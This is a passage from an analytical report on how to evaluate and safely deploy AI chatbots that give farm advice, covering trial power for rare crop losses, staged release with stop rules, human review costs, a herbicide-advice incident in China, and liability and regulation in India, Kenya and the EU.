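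Purchase records can help catch exaggeration in farmers' survey answers. Fabregas and colleagues found that the messages seemed to increase lime use more when it was measured by surveys than by purchase records. Some farmers may have bought lime elsewhere, but in one trial, those whose answers didn't match the records were less able to name the shop they had used, and more likely to name one that hadn't stocked lime at the time. For fertilizer, the two measures gave similar results.

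An adviser can also influence decisions that someone else makes. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital in China. Some patients could use a chatbot before seeing the doctor, and it tended to steer them away from medicines and towards diagnostic tests. Treatment then shifted the same way, even though doctors were still involved in the decisions.

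Something similar could happen when a farmer shows a chatbot's answer to a pesticide dealer. Before a trial, evaluators could compare how often the chatbot and local dealers recommend spraying, then check whether pesticide sales shift toward the chatbot's advice.

### The FarmerChat trials in Kenya and Ethiopia

Two large trials of FarmerChat are under way, one in Kenya and one in Ethiopia. Abate and colleagues registered both designs in advance, the Kenyan one as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025) and the Ethiopian one as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026).

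| | Kenya | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 600 villages, 3,000 observations | 317 villages, about 2,600 farmers and 317 extension agents |
| Groups | FarmerChat; a short video meant to raise farmers' ambitions; both; neither | Agents learn to use FarmerChat; agents learn to use it and also sign up farmers; neither |
| Main outcomes | Use of extension, knowledge and adoption of good practices, ability to make decisions | Use of FarmerChat, knowledge, confidence, adoption of improved practices, productivity |
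| Other outcomes | Production, income, consumption, food security | Opinions of FarmerChat, food security and consumption, anxiety about technology, aspirations |
| Planned end | March 2027 | January 2028 |

Neither trial has published results yet, and neither lists harm as an outcome. A fall in income or food security would be a warning sign, but the registered outcomes don't include crop failures, pesticide poisonings, unpaid debts or losses from wrong answers.

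Some of the main outcomes could improve when farmers are harmed. If FarmerChat persuaded farmers in Busia to buy the official fertilizer package, they might score higher for adopting improved practices while losing money. A farmer's confidence in her decisions could also rise whether or not the advice was right.

Farmers in the comparison villages may find FarmerChat on their own. About a quarter of the Kenyan users in the 60 Decibels survey found it through social media. If farmers in the comparison villages used it too, FarmerChat's benefits and harms would both look smaller than they are.

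Other trials have similar gaps. *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (2026) tested an advice app with 1,760 households in 160 villages in Uttar Pradesh, northern India. Some villages used the app through an agent, some used it directly, and some did both. The app increased the use of less familiar practices, such as intercropping and building low banks to hold water. The researchers measured awareness and adoption, which can't show whether the extra work benefited the farmers.

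A pilot trial of another WhatsApp chatbot will run in Kenya until January 2027, according to J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*. The Nigerian trial of risk information has no comparison group without a chatbot.

### Why a trial can miss severe losses

A trial's minimum detectable effect is the smallest average effect that a trial of its size can reliably find, by the same 80% and 5% standards as before. In the Ethiopian trial, the minimum detectable effect on yearly farm revenue is 21,900 birr, about 21% of the 103,346 birr average.

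Suppose FarmerChat caused 2% of farmers to lose half their revenue and had no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by:

*0.02 × 0.5 × 103,346 ≈ 1,030 birr*

This loss is about 21 times too small for the trial to detect reliably. The required sample grows with the square of the precision needed, so detecting the loss would take roughly 21.2², or 450, times as many farmers. That is more than a million farmers in over 140,000 villages.

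The planned trial would find a statistically significant fall in revenue only about 3.4% of the time, and chance alone would produce that result 2.5% of the time even if FarmerChat harmed nobody. The trial would therefore give almost no information about whether this harm is occurring.

A bigger trial might not help either, because other farmers' gains can hide the losses. If the remaining 98% of farmers each earned 5% more, average revenue would rise by about 4%. A trial with a million farmers would measure that gain precisely and still not reveal that one farmer in 50 had lost half her income.

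**Counting severe losses works much better than averaging revenue.** Suppose 5% of farmers normally lose more than half their crop, and an adviser raises this to 7%. If researchers assign farmers individually, they need:

*7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200 farmers in each group*

Farmers in the same village share weather and pests, so a trial that assigns whole villages needs more farmers. With eight farmers per village and an invented correlation of 0.05 between their losses, the correction used earlier for correlated errors multiplies the sample by 1 + 7 × 0.05, or 1.35. The trial then needs about 3,000 farmers in each group. This is a large trial, but researchers have run larger ones.

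The number of farmers needed depends heavily on how common severe losses already are. If 30% of farmers lost more than half their crop in an ordinary season, detecting a rise to 32% would take nearly four times as many farmers. Asking about a more specific loss, such as a crop killed by herbicide, would reduce that number because such losses are rarer without the adviser.

The calculation also assumes that the 2% applies to everyone in the villages with the service. In four of the text-message trials, between 54% and 92% of farmers in the message groups remembered getting farm advice by text. If half the farmers in a village use an adviser, the average effect across the village is half as large, and a trial needs about four times as many farmers to detect it.

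### A business chatbot that hurt weaker entrepreneurs

A trial of AI business advice in Kenya shows how an average can hide losses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which recruited 640 owners of small businesses, including poultry farms, restaurants and computer shops. The researchers randomly gave some owners a WhatsApp adviser that used GPT-4 and the others a standard business guide. They surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began.

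The researchers combined sales and profits into one index, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary between businesses. They had registered a plan to compare owners whose earlier results were above the median with those whose results were below it.

| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
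| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

The average effect was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. But the estimated effect was equivalent to a fall of nearly 10% in sales or profits for weaker owners and a rise of about 15% for stronger ones, though the evidence for the rise was weaker. Readers who saw only the average might reasonably have concluded that the adviser was harmless.

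The gap between weaker and stronger owners could be due to luck, since testing several comparisons makes a chance difference more likely. The researchers also planned comparisons by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, and neither showed a difference. The probability of seeing a gap this large by chance was 1.3%. Multiplying by three, a common correction for making three comparisons, gives 3.9%, which is still below the usual 5% limit. The size of the effect also may not apply to smallholders, because GPT-4 is an old model and the typical participant was a 26-year-old with a college degree.

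In a 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, they conclude that the questions and answers don't explain the gap, and that it seems to come from which advice the owners chose to follow.

The developers had told the business adviser to offer three to five suggestions in each reply, so an expert could approve every suggestion and an owner could still choose one that didn't suit her business. A farm chatbot might also list several options, such as a new seed variety, an extra dose of fertilizer and a cheaper change in planting date. A farmer with savings may choose well, while one who is already struggling may borrow to buy the fertilizer. A test that only scores the chatbot's answers would not detect this difference.

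### Naming the harm in advance

Researchers can make a trial better at finding harm by deciding beforehand which harms to count. For a farm adviser, these could include losing more than half a crop, falling ill after spraying, or selling animals to repay a loan for inputs. Researchers should define each harm precisely in the trial's registration and state when they will measure it. Otherwise, if they find more crop failures among users, they can dismiss the result as something they weren't looking for.

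The list of harms to test for should be short. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the adviser affects none of them, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will appear significant. They can reduce this risk by choosing two or three main harms and using a stricter test for the rest.

They should also choose a few groups to examine separately, such as women, farmers without savings and those with the lowest past yields. The Telangana trial shows that the effect of advice can also depend on what farmers already expected. If an adviser tells everyone to plant early, the advice will mainly affect those who had planned to plant late.

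A trial needs more farmers to measure effects in separate groups. Measuring the effect in each half of the sample as precisely as in the whole takes twice as many farmers. Detecting a difference in effects between the two halves takes about four times as many as detecting an average effect of the same size. A trial with too few farmers for this can still report results by group, but finding no difference would be weak evidence that the effects are the same.

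### Setting a limit for "no worse than"

A trial can fail to detect harm that occurred, so developers shouldn't treat a result that isn't statistically significant as evidence of safety, though they sometimes do. The Ethiopian trial's minimum detectable effect implies a 95% confidence interval of about 15% of average revenue on either side of the estimate. Even if the estimated effect were zero, the true effect could plausibly be a 14% loss.

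A non-inferiority test deals with this by requiring positive evidence that a service is not much worse than the alternative. Before the trial, researchers set a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. They conclude that the service is "no worse" only if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of the margin.

If the margin were a 5% fall in average revenue, the Ethiopian trial would need about 18 times as many farmers to have a good chance of ruling out a larger fall, even if FarmerChat had no effect on revenue. Even at that size, an adviser that caused 2% of farmers to lose half their revenue would usually pass, because the average would fall by only 1%.

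A limit on severe losses would protect farmers better. If 5% of farmers normally lose more than half their crop, the limit could be two extra cases per 100 farmers. With the same villages and correlation as before, a trial would need about 2,500 farmers in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless adviser stayed within the limit. A limit of one extra case per 100 would require four times as many farmers.

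Farmers and the officials responsible for the service should help set the limit before anyone sees the results, because statistics can't determine what it should be. Two extra severe losses per 100 farmers would mean 2,000 extra households with severe losses among 100,000 users, which may be far too many for a service with modest benefits.

The limit should also apply to the groups most at risk. In the business trial, the confidence interval for all owners ruled out an average loss of more than 0.06 standard deviations, but the estimated loss among weaker owners was 0.09.

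### Following up known bad answers

A trial studies all enrolled farmers, most of whom never receive a harmful answer. Evaluators can learn more about rare harm by searching the chatbot's records for wrong answers and identifying the farmers who received them.

Agronomists would review a random sample of answers within a day or two of the farmers receiving them. If an answer could do harm, staff would phone the farmer immediately with a correction and ask whether she had already acted on the original answer. After the harvest, an interviewer would visit to ask what she had spent and lost. 60 Decibels has already shown in a survey that researchers can match farmers' accounts to the answers they received. As in that survey, the interviewer shouldn't know which answers were wrong.

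Suppose an adviser gives 100,000 answers in a season, each to a different farmer, and agronomists review 3,000 of them. They find 60 harmful answers, and nine of the farmers who received these had already followed the advice and lost a large part of their crop as a result. Scaling up to all 100,000 farmers gives an estimate of 300 who lost crops this way. Because the estimate is based on only nine cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 140 to 570, but it is still much more informative than an average that barely changes.

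When staff phone farmers to correct dangerous advice, they may prevent some losses. If they do, the trial will underestimate the harm to farmers whose answers nobody reviews. Evaluators can't ethically withhold corrections to get a more accurate estimate, but they can count how many farmers were about to follow the advice when staff called.

Some losses would have happened anyway, so evaluators can compare farmers who got a bad answer with others in the same district who asked about the same problem and got a good one. This comparison is less reliable than a randomized one because farmers who get bad answers may speak a less common language, grow an unusual crop or find it harder to describe the problem, and any of these could also make a loss more likely.

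Evaluators who start from wrong answers also miss farmers who are harmed by following correct ones, as some of the weaker business owners may have been. To detect that harm, they still need a trial with a comparison group. They can combine the two methods by reviewing answers within the trial villages and counting severe losses in all of them. The trial would also need to cover several seasons, because unusual weather in one year can distort the results. If the advice could affect prices or pests, evaluators would also need to vary the share of farmers using the adviser between areas.

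## Releasing an adviser in stages and deciding when to stop

Trials that can count severe losses take years. In the meantime, a developer could release an adviser as soon as it works and improve it while farmers use it, or hold it back until there is good evidence that it is safe. There are serious arguments for both choices.

### The case for releasing now

1. Many farmers now get bad advice, self-interested advice or none.
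2. The adviser gives better advice than that, even counting its worst errors.
3. Each season of delay therefore costs farmers money, and sometimes health.
4. Some faults appear only when real farmers use the service.
5. Developers can correct those faults before they do more harm than the adviser prevents.

The first premise is well supported, at least for pesticides. In addition to the Andean study of dealers, Li and colleagues surveyed 36 farmers in Ghana, and 24 said they used to buy sprays from a local shop without advice when pests attacked. On the fourth premise, Collis and colleagues tell developers to "deploy early", because giving farmers a basic version reveals practical problems that development may not.

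Delay can also do harm beyond lost harvests. *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, an opinion piece in The Standard on Kenya's proposed AI law, warns that compliance costs can cripple small firms. It counts farm tools among the low-risk uses that should face lighter rules, but that label suits an app that looks up maize prices better than one that gives herbicide doses.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which developers have rarely tested. The fourth is true but doesn't justify a wide release. If 2,000 farmers each ask ten questions, a fault in one answer in 1,000 will turn up about 20 times. Releasing the adviser to a million farmers would expose 500 times as many people to the same fault.

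### The case for holding back

1. A farmer can't get a lost season back, and a large loss can leave her household poor for years.
2. Tests before release are too small to rule out rare severe errors, and one fault can reach thousands of farmers.
3. Farmers can't protect themselves, because a wrong answer sounds like a right one.
4. Whoever releases the adviser doesn't pay for the losses, so has too little reason to look for them.
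5. A developer can end a delay at any time, but can't undo a release for farmers who have already lost their crops.

The Pioneer's *When algorithms enter the field* gives the example of an Indian farmer whose app tells him to delay sowing because of a forecast dry spell. Heavy rain comes early, he loses his seed and the sowing window, and it is unclear who should be held responsible.

The last premise is weaker than it looks because, although the developer can reverse a delay, a farmer who follows a dealer's advice in the meantime and is poisoned can't undo the poisoning.

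### The facts that divide them

People who agree that farmers need advice and that severe losses matter could still take either side. Their choice would depend on what farmers would do without the adviser, how its severe errors compare with that baseline, how quickly staff would find and fix a fault, and who would pay for the damage.

The third fact can change the decision by itself. Suppose an adviser would bring 100,000 farmers an average gain of $3 each per season, so waiting a season costs them $300,000. A serious fault, if there is one, would cost them $2 million before anyone fixed it. If a season of small-scale testing would catch the fault, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault is above:

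*$300,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 15%*

If staff could find the fault within days of release and limit the damage to $400,000, the chance would have to be above 75%. All these figures are invented, and the calculation is biased towards early release because a dollar lost by a ruined household counts the same as any other dollar.

The developer can also start by releasing the adviser to a small number of farmers. This can reveal faults while limiting how many farmers they affect.

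### Four stages of release

A staged release starts much smaller than India's 2025 monsoon pilot, and the developer decides in advance what would stop the release. The thresholds below are invented examples for a chatbot that answers questions about crops.

| Stage | Test for entering it | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The adviser drafts answers but nobody sends them | In an offline test, every pesticide it recommends is registered for the crop | Agronomists find a fourth severe error in 1,550 drafts |
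| 2. Agronomists check every answer before it goes out | At most three severe errors in 1,550 drafts | Agronomists miss a third planted error out of 61, or farmers wait more than a day |
| 3. The adviser answers directly in a few districts for one season | At most three severe errors in the latest 15,500 drafts | Twelve of 2,500 users lose a crop to spraying, or staff trace any severe loss to a wrong answer |
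| 4. More districts join each season, and some villages wait | Severe losses at harvest are within the agreed limit | The new districts break a stage 3 limit |

In the first stage, farmers phone an existing service and its staff answer as usual. The adviser drafts its own answer to each question, and agronomists grade the drafts. If they find at most three severe errors in 1,550 drafts, testers can be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1 in 200. Finding none in 600 drafts would support the same conclusion, but an adviser with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail that shorter test 45% of the time and the longer one only 7% of the time.

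A severe error in 1 of every 200 answers would be far too many if the answers went straight to farmers, but in the second stage agronomists read every answer first. If they catch nine in ten severe errors, about 1 in 2,000 answers that reach farmers will contain one. To check their catch rate, the evaluator plants 61 dangerous errors in the drafts. If the agronomists miss no more than two, she can be 95% sure that they miss fewer than 10% of errors like these. A colleague who knows which errors are planted must remove any the agronomists miss before the answers go out. Waiting time is limited because a farmer with caterpillars in her maize may go to a dealer if the reply takes days.

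Before agronomists stop checking each draft, the drafts should be as safe as the checked answers were, so the third stage requires ten times as many drafts with the same three errors. If herbicide advice fails this test but planting advice passes, agronomists can keep checking the herbicide answers.

Once farmers receive unchecked answers, the developer has to count farmers' losses as well as the adviser's errors. Suppose 5 in 2,500 farmers normally lose a crop to a wrong spray each season. Chance alone would produce 12 or more such losses in about one season in 200, or more often if losses cluster in villages. If the adviser caused the same loss for one extra farmer in 200, there would be at least 12 losses in 93% of seasons. To check whether five was the right number to expect, the developer can look at villages chosen by lot to go without the adviser. If they also have 12 losses, a bad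 batch of herbicide may be responsible. At harvest, the developer compares all severe losses in the two groups, using a limit set beforehand.

In the fourth stage, the developer should limit the number of users to what it could afford if something went wrong:

*most users = farmers a relief fund can compensate ÷ share of users one fault could harm*

In the earlier example of a planted error in a manual, 2.25% of farmers received the wrong dose. If 40% of them followed that advice, the fault would harm 0.9% of users. A fund able to compensate 500 farmers could then cover about 55,000 users. The villages that wait until a later season should be chosen by lot, which is fair when the service can't reach everyone at once.

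When a release has to stop, it is safer to move the adviser back a stage and have agronomists check its answers again than to switch it off. A farmer who planted on its advice may need help with weeds a month later.

### Why farming slows this down

The first two stages can take a few months. The length of the later stages depends on the crop, because some mistakes take longer to show than others. The wrong herbicide can kill a crop overnight, and badly timed sowing shows within weeks, but a farmer may not discover that she wasted money on fertilizer until she has weighed and sold the harvest.

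In the parts of Ghana that Li and colleagues studied, the main season runs from April to August and a shorter one from September to November. A developer there could complete the third stage and the first expansion in one year. Where there is only one rainy season a year, the same two steps take two years, and a developer who isn't ready when the rains arrive must wait another year. In both cases, each step still tests the adviser in only one season's weather.

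AI models change much faster than that. If a developer replaces the model in July, the harvest results reflect advice from both models. The developer could keep the same model all season, apart from urgent corrections, and put the replacement through first-stage testing on the season's questions. This gives clearer evidence, but farmers may go months without the best available model.

### Review by agronomists in Ghana

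Pezego, the Ghanaian pest adviser, closely resembles the second stage, because an extension officer reviews each new draft after the system checks it against the pesticide register.

Its main test used simulated cases and an automatic judge, so it measured what each safeguard added but not the effect on harvests. The underlying model alone followed every safety rule in 62% of cases. Searching ordinary documents raised this to 71%, and searching a structured pesticide database raised it to 83%. Adding a step in which the system criticizes and rewrites its own drafts brought it to 89%. The full system, which also reuses approved answers, reached 94%. These figures don't include any corrections by officers, who would have had to catch the violations in the remaining 6%.

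Pezego answered 60% of the simulated cases with a stored answer that needed no new review. Real farmers' questions may repeat less often. Also, if an officer approves a wrong answer, it may be reused in every similar case that follows.

The evidence on human review comes from 135 reports that officers created in training workshops. They made substantive changes to 19 of the drafts (14%), and 16 of those changes involved the choice of pesticide or its dose. The paper doesn't grade the changes by severity, and some only added a local brand name. The automatic judge caught 16 of the 19 drafts that needed changes and wrongly flagged two others. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 40%. (These counts imply an agreement score of about 0.84, not the published 0.77.)

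In a separate survey, 14 of 30 officers said they had noticed the AI make mistakes, which the paper wrongly describes as mistakes in nearly half of the cases. The published response time, under 13 seconds for 95% of cases, excludes the wait for an officer.

### How many agronomists a large service would need

Li and colleagues don't report how long a review takes, so the following estimates assume five minutes per answer. They also assume that each agronomist reviews for 120 hours a month and that the service receives a million questions a month. The rates of reuse and flagging come from Pezego.

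| What agronomists check | Answers a month | Agronomists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1,000,000 | 694 |
| Only answers that nobody has approved before | 404,000 | 281 |
| Only new answers that the automatic judge flags | 54,000 | 37 |

Checking everything would occupy between a seventh and a quarter of Kenya's public extension agents. They have little time to spare, and the officers in the Ghanaian survey support an average of almost 1,500 farmers each. Questions also bunch around planting and pest outbreaks, so the busiest month would need more reviewers than the table shows.

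At a hypothetical reviewer salary of $500 a month, full review would also add 35 cents to the cost of each answer, or more than $8 for a farmer who asks 24 questions. According to IndiaAI, Digital Green wants FarmerChat to cost less than $1 per user.

The cheapest option in the table is affordable, but if the judge's miss rate is the same as in the workshop, about 9,000 answers that an officer would have changed would reach farmers each month. A sensible compromise is to have agronomists check every new answer about pesticides or large purchases, plus a random sample of the rest.

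### Noticing and correcting harm after release

Harm can be widespread even when few farmers complain, because a farmer must first notice the damage, suspect the advice and know whom to call. If half of the harmed farmers blame the adviser and one in ten of those complains, each complaint represents 20 harmed farmers. Two complaints about the same crop and product in one week should therefore be enough for staff to check the adviser's answers.

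凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a farmer in Chuzhou lost his sesame crop after following a chatbot's complete plan for spraying weeds and insects from the air. The plan included fomesafen, a herbicide that a nearby pesticide shop said was for soybean fields and unsafe on sesame. The crop was dying the day after spraying. When the farmer challenged the chatbot, it identified fomesafen as the cause. Small print at the top of the conversation warned that AI answers could be wrong, but he had never noticed it.

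Customer service staff told the reporter that the software combines public information from the internet. They said they would look for the source of the error and register the farmer's loss, but the reporter had heard nothing more by publication. Chinese media put the damage at about 150,000 yuan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*.

Public records of such cases help only a little. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed which chatbot was involved, so other sesame growers who use it can't be warned. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), gives the area as 150 acres, but it was 150 *mu*, a Chinese unit, or about 25 acres.

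Developers can find more harm by phoning farmers than by waiting for them to complain. If a fault damages the crops of one in 50 farmers who ask about herbicides, calling 150 of those farmers at random gives a 95% chance of reaching at least one whose crops were damaged. Staff should time the calls to suit the advice, phoning a few days after the farmer sprays, a few weeks after sowing, or after harvest if the advice was about fertilizer.

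Test plots can reveal some errors before farmers act on them. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* describes a trial in which an AI system made the decisions for a plot through a whole season, alongside plots that experienced farmers managed. The AI system ranked in the top third. However, it had detailed data on soil, weather and past performance, which a smallholder's chatbot usually lacks, and a good result on one plot is little evidence about rare errors.

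In Chuzhou, spraying a few square metres of sesame and waiting a day would have been enough to expose the mistake, with almost no loss. A developer could try each new herbicide recommendation this way, and the adviser could tell farmers to do the same before treating a whole field. The method works only for damage that shows quickly, and it can't detect a danger to the person spraying.

When staff confirm an error, they need a record of who received it. A correction should name the crop and product, tell the farmer to stop, and explain what to do if she has already acted. For a severe error, staff should phone anyone who doesn't confirm that she has read the message. The share of losses they can prevent is:

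*farmers who haven't acted yet × farmers reached × farmers who follow the correction*

With invented values of 70%, 80% and 75%, a correction on the first day prevents 42% of the losses. If the share of farmers who haven't acted falls from 70% to 20% by the fifth day and the other two values stay the same, a correction that day prevents 12%.

### Who is liable

In most cases it is unclear whether a farmer who loses a crop could recover any of the loss. For India's national adviser, The Secretariat's *Bharat VISTAAR AI farming revolution or risky gamble* says accountability for losses "remains unclear". The Indian Council of Agricultural Research, which supplies much of the adviser's material, tells users of its own web portal to verify information before acting on it and disclaims liability for any loss. That disclaimer covers the portal and doesn't settle how a court would treat the AI adviser.

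The European Union has gone furthest towards making developers pay for harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes that too difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. Companies can't avoid this liability through their terms of use.

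A farmer would still have trouble using the directive to claim for a lost crop. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, which rules out most commercial crops, though a family that eats part of its harvest might have a case. It does cover poisoning. However, its introduction, reproduced by Lexaris, says that information is not a product, so a company could argue that a wrong dose is only information. The directive also applies to products supplied in the EU, so it would probably not help a farmer in Kenya or India.

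### Whether anyone requires testing first

None of the rules and published policies described here currently requires a farm chatbot to pass a safety test before release.

- **India:** The government runs the largest service itself, and no rule appears to require such a test.
- **Kenya:** There is no dedicated AI law in force, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). A bill had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026.
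- **European Union:** The AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, but farm advice is not among the eight sensitive areas in Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a German regulator's guide. An adviser might be covered if it also decided who gets public benefits. Even then, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that these duties have been postponed to December 2027.
- **Gates Foundation:** The report on its pilots by Collis and colleagues warns that wrong advice can cost farmers dearly, but it describes no safety test that an adviser had to pass before launch. Rigorous studies of the effect on yields and livelihoods were to come afterwards. Individual grant agreements may contain stricter terms.

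Kenya's bill could change this. It would class agriculture as a high-risk sector and require developers to assess risks, provide human oversight and study the effect on human rights, according to Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*. A new AI commissioner would audit systems and monitor them after release, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026). But EY (2026) notes that later regulations would set the assessment methods, so a developer might satisfy the law with paperwork alone, without a field trial. Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* reports that some analysts also see gaps in how the bill handles liability.

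Even without a law, funders could pay for each stage only after the adviser passes the previous one, and require a compensation fund. Suppose 1 answer in 2,000 contains a severe error, 40% of the farmers who receive one follow it, and each loses $300. A million answers would then cause losses of $60,000, so full compensation would cost 6 cents per answer, plus the cost of checking claims. The developer would also have a financial reason to find faults early.
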